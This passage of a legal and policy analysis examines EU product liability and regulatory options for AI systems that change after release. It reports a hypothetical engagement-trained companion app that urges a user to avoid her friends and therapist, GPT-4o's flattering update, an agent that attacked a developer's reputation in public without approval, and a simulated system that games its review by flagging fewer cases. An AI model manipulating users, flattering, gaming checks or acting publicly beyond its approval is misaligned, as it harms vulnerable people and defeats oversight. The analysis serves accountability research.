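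Izquierdo Grau would apply the learning criterion only to generative AI, which he describes as systems that keep learning from their surroundings. That description is inaccurate because most generative models keep the same weights while in use. The article's own wording is a better guide. Like "adaptiveness" in the AI Act, it could also cover an agent that changes through its stored memory.

### When a maker can blame events after release

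A maker is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist at release, or that it arose later. This is fair to the maker of a ladder, who cannot stop the owner leaving it out to rust. Software makers often can intervene after a sale, so Article 11(2) removes the defence when the defect is due to one of these causes and the cause is within the manufacturer's control:

- a related service, meaning a digital service the product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system
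- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification of the product

Recital 50 says this includes defects resulting from machine-learning algorithms, so a product that changes by learning is treated like one that changes through an update.

A manufacturer has control if it is able to supply updates, even if it never does. It also has control if it supplies a component or update, modifies the product, or consents to someone else doing so. For example, if a television maker presents a video app as part of its product, but buyers have to download the app from another company, the television maker is liable for defects in the app alongside the app's maker. Making an add-on technically possible does not amount to consent. This limit would help the maker of an agent program if a user gave the agent a hostile personality file.

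The directive does not require anyone to provide updates. But if a maker could have supplied a necessary safety update and did not, it cannot argue that the defect arose after release. If the maker supplied the update and the owner failed to install it, the maker may owe less or nothing.

Another defence protects a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at release or while the maker controlled the product. The maker's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence would be hard to use for an app that learns from user feedback, because Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 that such training can teach a model to target vulnerable users. Countries may also restrict the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

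### A companion app that learns from one user

In a hypothetical case, a company releases a companion app in January 2027. Each night the app retrains a small adapter for each user, rewarding replies that led to longer conversations. The app passes its release tests and behaves well for months. One user, Anna, writes most when the app agrees that her friends have let her down. By September it is urging her to avoid them and to stop seeing her therapist. She develops severe depression, which a doctor diagnoses, and cannot work for three months.

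The directive covers her injury because it was diagnosed. She can claim her lost income and the cost of treatment, while compensation for suffering depends on national law. If the app had only made her unhappy, she would have no claim.

**The maker hosts the model.** The company runs the app on its own servers and can change it at any time. It may be able to prove that the January version would never have given Anna this advice, but that does not help, because it controlled the software that changed. It also does not matter that no employee approved the nightly changes. Anna must still prove that the app was defective and caused her depression, and the company may argue that something else caused it.

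Running the model on Anna's computer does not free the company from liability if it can still send updates, because that ability is enough for control. The company may know much less about what the app has learned, particularly if Anna's conversations never leave her computer. It would then struggle to notice that she needed a safety update, but it still could not defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after release.

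The result could differ if the company sold a finished copy that it cannot update. The company could then argue that its control ended with the sale and that the defect developed later. That argument might still fail, because recital 50 treats software as within the manufacturer's control where the manufacturer supplied it, and the company supplied the learning algorithm.

| How the app runs | Does the maker keep control? | Can the maker argue that the defect arose after release? |
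|---|---|---|
| On the maker's servers | Yes | No |
| On Anna's computer, with updates available from the maker | Yes | No |
| On Anna's computer, with no means of updating it | Probably not, but recital 50 makes this uncertain | Possibly |
| On Anna's computer, after an outsider retrained it without the maker's consent | Not over the retraining | Yes, if the retraining caused the defect |

In the first three cases, Anna can also argue that the defect was present in January, because the company released an app that rewarded long conversations and set no limits on what it could learn to say. She would say this design led to the harmful advice in September. This is probably her best argument against a company that cannot update the app. Her lawyers could test it by letting a fresh copy learn from a simulated lonely user and checking whether it develops the same habit.

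Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, recommend a related test for customised models. If the original version has been kept, experts can give it the same inputs to see whether the harmful output comes from it or from later changes. In Anna's case, a safe answer from the January version would suggest that the app learned the behaviour later. This evidence would help a company that had lost control, but it would not rebut her argument about the design.

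The evidence would be easier to find if the company hosted the app, since it would probably hold the conversations, the rewards and the successive adapters. Once Anna has made her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or its link to her illness, once she shows that it is likely, and she does not have to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

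These rules could give a company a reason to stop offering updates, which might make its product less safe. Stopping would have limited benefit for the company, however, because it could still be liable for the original design.

### The ten-year limit

An injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A final limit, the expiry period, normally ends ten years after release, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to emerge.

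Izquierdo Grau argues that a fixed ten-year period does not suit products that keep learning. If the companion app came out in January 2027 and learned a dangerous behavior in 2036, someone injured that December would have only weeks to sue. Someone injured in February 2037 would be too late, even if the company still hosted the app and retrained it every night.

Izquierdo Grau proposes that the ten-year limit should begin when the product leaves the manufacturer's control. The European Law Institute had suggested that the limit should not protect a maker from claims over machine learning unless the maker proved that the defect was present at release, but legislators did not adopt this. Izquierdo Grau also gives the arguments for keeping the present limit, which are that technology becomes obsolete quickly and that a fixed period makes liability easier to insure.

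His criticism is sound, especially for an app that keeps its name while its maker replaces the underlying models. A particular model can reasonably be expected to become obsolete and disappear within ten years, but a popular service may last much longer. His remedy is harder to accept as a reading of the current law, because Article 17 plainly starts the period at release. For a hosted app, his remedy would also delay the start until the maker shut the app down, which would come close to the unlimited liability that recital 57 rejects. Legislators would probably have to amend the directive to adopt it.

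The rule on substantial modification already partly solves this problem, because such a modification starts a new ten-year period. Under recital 40, continuous learning can count as a substantial modification, and the modified product is then treated as newly supplied when the change happens. If the companion app changed substantially in March 2034, the new period would run until March 2044.

Where product safety law defines a substantial modification, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, that definition applies. Otherwise, a substantial modification must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

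This test is as hard to apply to gradual change as the AI Act's, and if each user's copy learns separately, each could have its own ten-year period. If the maker foresaw a change and covered it in its risk assessment, that change may not restart the period. Careful planning would then shorten the time the maker is liable, although the risk assessment could also help a claimant show that the danger was discoverable.

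An outsider who substantially modifies a product without the maker's consent and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want this rule to match the AI Act, so that anyone who becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model also becomes its manufacturer. The Commission's one-third compute threshold for becoming a provider misses small, dangerous changes, so they would combine a compute threshold with an assessment of new or increased risks.

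### Older products and late national laws

Products released on or before 8 December 2026 stay under the old law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says that a later "substantial modification or update" may bring them under the new one. The directive's text suggests that an update does so only if it is a substantial modification. A chatbot released in 2025 could therefore receive weekly updates and remain under the old law, which did not clearly treat software as a product.

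Member states also have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three of the 27 that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five that had made no publicly known progress. There appears to be no newer count for the whole EU. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

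The delay matters because an injured person generally cannot rely on a directive when suing a private company. Courts in a country that has missed the deadline must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. If Anna lived in Germany, she could use the new rules against an app released in January 2027. In a country that had not implemented the directive by the time she was injured, she might first have to persuade a court that the app was a product.

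## What rules could attach to instead of release

A court can order compensation after an AI system has injured someone, but a rule meant to prevent the injury has to apply earlier, while the system is still changing. Composer, GPT-4o and MJ Rathbun changed in different ways, so they are useful cases for testing what such a rule could attach to.

| | Composer | GPT-4o | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|---|
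| What changed | The weights, in a new checkpoint about every five hours | The weights, in one update in April 2025 | Possibly the personality file and memory; there is no sign of retraining |
| Where the data came from | Programmers' reactions to the current checkpoint | Several sources, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | The operator's instructions, and whatever the agent read and did |
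| Who controlled the change | Cursor | OpenAI | The operator, who let the agent edit its own file |
| When someone could detect it | During live training, once the rate of edits began to fall | Before launch, with a test for flattery; OpenAI noticed about three days into the rollout | Whenever someone read the file; in practice, after the attack appeared |
| Could a test before release have caught it? | Not before the first release; later checks on checkpoints could have | Yes, if OpenAI had measured flattery | Not a test of the models alone; a test of the whole agent might have, if the file was combative from the start |

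Composer and GPT-4o changed after release, partly in response to their users, and MJ Rathbun may have changed in response to its own experience. In each case someone could correct the behaviour. Cursor adjusted a reward, OpenAI restored an earlier version, and MJ Rathbun's operator could have rewritten a text file or switched the agent off. The cases differ mainly in how closely anyone was watching. Cursor tracked the behaviour that went wrong, OpenAI tracked other things, and MJ Rathbun's operator did not review what the agent published.

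A rule could attach to the release, the computing power used, a learning process approved in advance, measured behaviour, control over the change, or a set schedule. None of these requires a regulator to prove which stage of training caused a behaviour, which is often impossible.

### The release

A check at release suits GPT-4o best. OpenAI had a fixed set of weights before it launched the update, and a test for flattery could have blocked the launch. But the rule would have to count updates as releases, because a rule that counted only new model names would have applied once, in May 2024. With Composer, a check on the first release would have come too early, and a 30-day wait for every checkpoint would largely end the live training.

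The AI agent MJ Rathbun had no release in the usual sense, since its operator assembled it from existing models and software and switched it on. Registering it on the day it was switched on would have recorded very little. *Recursive Governance* (2026) explains that an agent chooses its tools and steps as it works, so a register's usual entries, such as inputs, outputs and validation status, depend on the agent's state at the time.

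For systems that do have releases, the difficulty is deciding which updates count. Schnurr proposes that EU regulators give companies criteria for this, written for engineers as much as lawyers. Under these criteria, an update to a high-risk system probably matters in any of these cases:

- It adds functions that bring new or greater risks.
- It significantly affects how well the system does its job.
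- It significantly affects qualities such as bias, robustness or interpretability.

Schnurr also sorts changes by where they happen. These categories fit Composer, GPT-4o and MJ Rathbun well, although none of them is a high-risk system under the Act.

| Where the change happens | Schnurr's examples | Closest match in the three cases |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Fine-tuning on different data; post-training on new human feedback | Composer's checkpoints; GPT-4o's April update |
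| The wider system | New tools or data sources; revised system prompts | OpenAI's emergency change to ChatGPT's prompt; any edits to MJ Rathbun's file |
| Safeguards | New filters or safety thresholds | None known |
| Organisation | New arrangements for human oversight | The operator telling MJ Rathbun to respond without asking |

Finally, Schnurr suggests listing which changes count and which do not, with worked examples. EU guidance on medical device software already does this and includes a flowchart.

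The categories are the strongest part of the proposal, because a rule that covered only weights would miss most of the changes in the table. The criteria would have trouble with the flattery in GPT-4o's April update. Nobody had set a requirement for flattery, so an engineer comparing the update with the requirements would have found nothing wrong. A company could get around a list by splitting one listed change into several smaller ones that are not on it. Schnurr also wants to exempt routine updates, so that companies are not afraid to improve their products. That makes sense for most updates, but the exemption could have covered the GPT-4o update, which looked routine to OpenAI.

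### Training compute

Compute is the easiest to check, since a company can calculate it from its own records. A rule based on compute would cover Composer 2.5, because Cursor did most of the training itself. But measuring compute would not have revealed that live training was teaching Composer to ask too many questions, and MJ Rathbun's text files used no training compute.

Wilf-Townsend expects compute to become a less useful basis for rules as models learn from individual users. A threshold based on the compute used in the original training is a proxy for what the model can do when that training ends. If each user's copy then develops differently, there will be at least as many models as users, and the original figure will not accurately indicate what any of them can do.

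A company could stay below a compute threshold by training small adapters or storing lessons in memory. Compute thresholds therefore work better for deciding which developers should have the heaviest duties than for deciding which changes to inspect.

### A learning process approved in advance

If regulators cannot inspect every changed model, they could limit how developers let models change. Wilf-Townsend raises this option but leaves open whether anyone can permit some kinds of learning and block others. Akhtyamov tested one way to do this in a simulated credit business (*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, 2026).

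The design freezes the model's weights and lets the system change only its "harness", meaning its instructions, rules for using tools and arrangement of components. Akhtyamov's reason is that a supervisor can read a change to a text file, trace its cause and reverse it, whereas nobody can break a weight update down into named changes.

In the simulation, software screens names for possible compliance problems. At first it flags certain matches if the person holds at least 25% of the first company in an ownership chain. A regulator then reinterprets the rule, and in the hardest version the 25% threshold applies to the person's effective stake along the whole chain. Someone who owns 50% of a company that owns 40% of another has an effective stake of 20% in the second company, so the old software would wrongly flag that person.

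The system looks for changes to its harness that would fix the errors, and every candidate has to pass through a gate:

1. The gate runs the candidate on past cases, which the system has relabelled under the new rule.
2. The candidate must reduce the type of error that prompted it by a statistically significant amount.
3. It may spoil no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right.
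4. The gate records its decision before any change takes effect. Each record is mathematically linked to the one before, so anyone checking the log can detect a deleted record.

The improvement in step 2 is:

(errors fixed − errors introduced) ÷ cases where that error was possible

One rejected candidate would have stopped treating a category of matches as grounds for a flag. Among 4,561 cases, it removed 287 false alarms and introduced 4, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points. But it failed step 3 because it would also have gotten wrong 864 (12.9%) of the 6,696 cases that the current version got right.

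Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 candidate changes, and none of the 144 increased errors on past cases the gate had not seen. Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a simpler check, which admitted any change that reduced errors visible in recent work. That version admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 of the 90 runs the software ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

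The simpler check failed in the simulation because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they noticed false alarms and overlooked most misses. The software could therefore look better by flagging fewer cases. In one group of runs, its false-alarm rate matched the ideal, but it missed an average of 80% of real cases. Similarly, Composer's users can object only to faults they notice.

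The gate also had drawbacks. In the hardest setting, it blocked the correct repair in half the runs because random noise made that repair appear to spoil too many cases. Doubling the tolerance to 1% solved this without admitting anything harmful. The gate was also useless until someone had written the new rule in a form the software could apply, because with the old labels it rejected all 8,490 candidates.

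The results are good evidence for the gate's logic but much weaker evidence about real AI agents. The agent in the simulation was a fixed rule with some added noise, not a language model, and the candidates came from a prepared list that included the right answer. The experiment also did not test the design's commitment to freezing the weights. Akhtyamov acknowledges that the check for harmful changes was weak, because the unseen cases came from the same stream as the ones the gate used.

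Composer could not operate under this design, because its method is to change the weights. Cursor could instead submit a plan listing its rewards and how it processes the data. But that plan might have included the rule for discarding broken tool calls, and an inspector could easily have approved it, because Cursor's own engineers had not foreseen the trouble the rule would cause. If GPT-4o had required a plan, someone would at least have had to review the new thumbs-up reward. For MJ Rathbun, a gate on edits to the personality file would have taken little effort and preserved the missing history, but someone would still have needed to install it and devise a test that a combative instruction would fail.

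A company could satisfy this kind of rule with a broad plan and lenient tests. Akhtyamov's simulated cases contain no information on sex or ethnicity, for example, so the gate could allow a change whose few new errors all fell on one group. The gate also cannot detect changes that a supplier makes to the underlying model. *KYA* (2026), which describes a system for tracking agents' settings, lists the same limitation, along with undetected changes in the data a tool returns and in the documents an agent searches.

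### Behaviour measured against a fixed baseline

A rule could apply whenever a system behaves differently from the version someone assessed, regardless of how it changed. This would have suited Composer particularly well, because comparing it with the original version would have shown its gradual drift.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) applies this idea to what companies should tell users. Update opacity occurs when a system gives a new answer to the same input after an update and even an expert user cannot tell why. Announcing every update would overwhelm users with notices, while announcing none would leave them relying on habits formed with an older version. The paper proposes two thresholds. If an update takes the system outside the range its provider assessed, the provider must act, for instance by reassessing the system or withdrawing the update. If the system stays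 inside that range but has moved far enough from its original behaviour, the provider must tell users.

The simplest version of the second limit adds up the changes in several measurements:

distance = |change in measure 1| + |change in measure 2| + …

The provider discloses the update when the distance passes a threshold set in advance. In this invented example for a coding agent, the threshold is 10 percentage points.

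| Version | Tasks done correctly | Requests that lead to an edit | Requests answered with a question | Distance from assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed version | 80% | 90% | 6% | – |
| After 10 updates | 81% | 87% | 9% | 7 |
| After 20 updates | 82% | 84% | 12% | 14 |

If the change is steady, each update adds only 0.7 points, and the total first passes 10 at the fifteenth update. The improvement in correct answers also counts towards the distance, although Ferrario and Hatherley would let a provider weight losses more than gains.

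Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the need for disclosure with a hypothetical system that helps hospital staff decide where to treat stroke patients. The provider retrains the system after new scanner software changes the images. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now handles some elderly patients differently. Four days later, a doctor unaware of the change follows the system's advice to monitor a patient who should have gone to a specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. To address this, they would put a short notice in the software, with a fuller summary one click away and a detailed record for auditors. This is sensible, but they have not tested whether such notices change what doctors do.

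Disclosure would have helped less with GPT-4o. A notice saying that ChatGPT had become more agreeable might have made some users sceptical, but OpenAI could not have written it without first measuring flattery. Choosing what to measure is the hardest part of any rule based on behaviour. The easiest way for a company to comply without reducing risk would be to choose measurements that rarely change.

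When a system develops separately for each user, regulators also have to decide whose copy to test. Wilf-Townsend thinks they may want to examine individual copies. They could examine a random sample rather than every copy. If 2% of copies behaved badly, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Regulators would still need a test that revealed the behaviour, and they could not sample copies running on private computers.

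An agent such as MJ Rathbun needs a baseline that includes its memory and instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for "runtime assurance", which means checking that an agent's accumulated state and actions still have the properties validated before deployment. Developers would save copies of the agent's memory so that they could restore an earlier version, and would check new information before the agent stored it in long-term memory. Monitoring would run independently of the agent, which matters for MJ Rathbun because its file relied on the agent to report its own edits.

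Restoring an earlier file may not restore the earlier behaviour. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave a language model a cautious description of itself, replaced it with a decisive one, and let the model store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then put back the cautious description but kept the memories. Another model rated how decisive the answers were. The average score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the edit and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration:

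(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the change had survived. The experiment was small, with five tasks and one family of models. In a second test, Tallam ran ten tasks on two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and compared the meaning of the answers without using a model as judge. After restoration, the answers were on average nearly 80% as far from the originals as they had been before it. But Tallam did not test the original description with the same memories added from the start. The memories in this test were general technical questions and answers, so their presence alone may have altered the responses.

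Even if the exact figure does not hold, anyone who orders an operator to restore an agent's personality file should also have its memory restored or examined, and then test the agent. Tallam adds that heavy monitoring of one part of an agent can make that part less informative. If inspectors read only the personality file, the file could stay stable and pass every inspection while the agent's memory changed its behaviour.

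### Control over the change

A rule can also attach to whoever can make or reverse a change. For Composer and GPT-4o this is simple, because Cursor and OpenAI chose the rewards, ran the training and could replace the result. This is also the only approach that clearly covers MJ Rathbun's operator, who never trained a model or released a product.

Wilf-Townsend expects problems for this approach if learning from users moves control away from the companies that understand the models best. Rules aimed at a company's general practices would also weaken, because important changes would happen after the company had finished its work. He sees a strong argument for holding users responsible when they deliberately modify a model to do something illegal. But regulators may struggle to find those users, and some would be unable to pay for the harm.

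MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous, so the first of these problems already exists. One answer is to give each party duties that match what it can change. The operator could review the agent's public posts. OpenClaw's developers could make it harder to delete the instruction to ask before acting in public, and could save every version of the personality file by default. The model makers could test how their models behave with a combative persona. No single duty would have guaranteed a different outcome, but the developers' duties would have worked even with a careless operator.

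An operator should not be able to escape responsibility by arguing that the agent acted independently. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority took this position on personal data in February 2026. In its view, an organisation that deploys an agent and decides its purposes remains legally responsible for how the agent processes data, however autonomously it works.

Identifying the responsible party takes little effort, but it doesn't establish when that party must act or what it must test, so this approach has to be combined with one of the others. Companies could also arrange to have control on paper only. *KYA* describes an agent that is set up for a mix of human and automatic decisions but runs by itself 90% of the time. Regulators would need records of who approved what, because the settings alone could mislead them.

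### The calendar

Rules could attach to regular reviews, which take place whether or not anyone has judged a change to be important. Schnurr suggests using them as a backstop. Companies could make small updates freely, but would check from time to time whether the updates together amounted to a substantial modification. Schnurr adds that regulators should weigh the reviews against the extra work they would create.

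Anthropic already does some of its safety reporting on a schedule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires Risk Reports on the safety of its models. The company has committed to publishing one every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The reports cover all of its deployed models, so the duty to publish them does not depend on a particular launch. The policy also allows for updates on individual models' risks between reports.

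A company that sets its own evaluation deadlines can also relax them. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its public log of changes to the policy that one set of evaluations in 2024 finished three days after a three-month deadline. The company used the extra time to improve the tests, and then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay was trivial and the reason for the longer interval is credible, since a hurried evaluation can miss what a model can do. But at Cursor's maximum pace, the longer interval would raise the number of checkpoints between reviews from about 430 to about 860.

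A quarterly review would probably have caught a slow drift like Composer's, if nobody had noticed it sooner. It would almost certainly have missed the other two cases, because OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within about five days and MJ Rathbun's GitHub account was 11 days old when the attack appeared. A review's scope matters as well as its timing. Anthropic's reports cover catastrophic risk, so they would not normally include flattery or an attack on one developer's reputation.

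Tallam proposes setting the interval between reviews by the deepest part of the system that is changing. Memory is harder to inspect and reverse than a personality file, so if an agent rewrites its memory every day, a monthly review of its personality file is too infrequent. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving an agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals and monitoring its behaviour continuously, with a reassessment whenever it passes a set limit. This would cover sudden changes better than a fixed schedule alone.

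A developer could exploit a fixed review date by shipping a cautious version just before it and a riskier one just after. Regulators could respond by choosing some of the dates at random, or by requiring a review after a certain number of updates as well as after a certain time.

### Privacy, small firms and slower fixes

Several of these rules depend on watching systems closely, and Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies could raise privacy concerns. An assistant's memory may contain its user's health problems, family arguments and finances. An inspector can avoid reading most of this by sending invented test questions to a copy of the system and collecting only the scores. This method works on a company's own servers but would be much more intrusive on someone's home computer.

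Investigators also need old records that privacy law may require to be deleted. Finding out how MJ Rathbun became combative required its history, whereas the Spanish authority wants an agent's memory kept separate for each user and purpose, deleted after strict time limits, and erasable on request. Erasing a memory can erase the evidence of what caused a change, so Nannini and colleagues are only partly right that both goals lead to the same design, with memory that is limited, auditable and erasable. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full history of an agent's instructions, which usually contain little about other people, and delete personal memories on schedule. The system could keep a digital fingerprint of each deleted memory, which would help show when the memory changed without revealing what it contained.

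Small firms can fairly complain about cost, because a test suite may be as expensive for a company with ten employees as for OpenAI. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, and notes that one analysis could cover a broad group of models instead of each release. But an exemption for everyone below a certain size would include MJ Rathbun's operator, a single person who caused serious trouble for a stranger. Duties could instead depend on what a system can do. An agent that posts in public under its own name could need a saved history and a person who reviews its posts, whoever runs it, while a similar agent that only drafts text for its owner would need neither. If the software saved the history automatically, this would cost a hobbyist almost nothing.

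The most serious objection is that a rule slowing harmful updates would also slow repairs. A 30-day review of OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o would have left hundreds of millions of people with the flattering version for another 30 days. Regulators could avoid this by letting a company return at any time to a version it had already assessed and report the change afterwards.

A new repair is harder because nobody has assessed it yet. The rules could let the company release it immediately, with permission that expires after, say, 14 days unless the repair passes a full assessment. Without an expiry date, companies would have a reason to call ordinary updates emergencies. Even a return to an old version needs a quick test, because someone may have since discovered a security flaw in it, and an agent's newer memories may carry the bad behaviour over.

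Checks do not always make repairs slower, either. Akhtyamov compared the gated system with an engineer who installed the correct repair 2,000 cases after the rule changed. At medium difficulty, the gated system made fewer excess errors for all three kinds of rule change. When only the ownership threshold moved, for example, it made 82, compared with 295 for the engineer. The engineer did better in the hardest setting, where the gate often blocked the right answer. These results show that an automatic check can take much less time than a 30-day review, provided someone has already decided the right answers. They do not show that automatic repair is generally faster, because the 2,000-case delay was an assumption.
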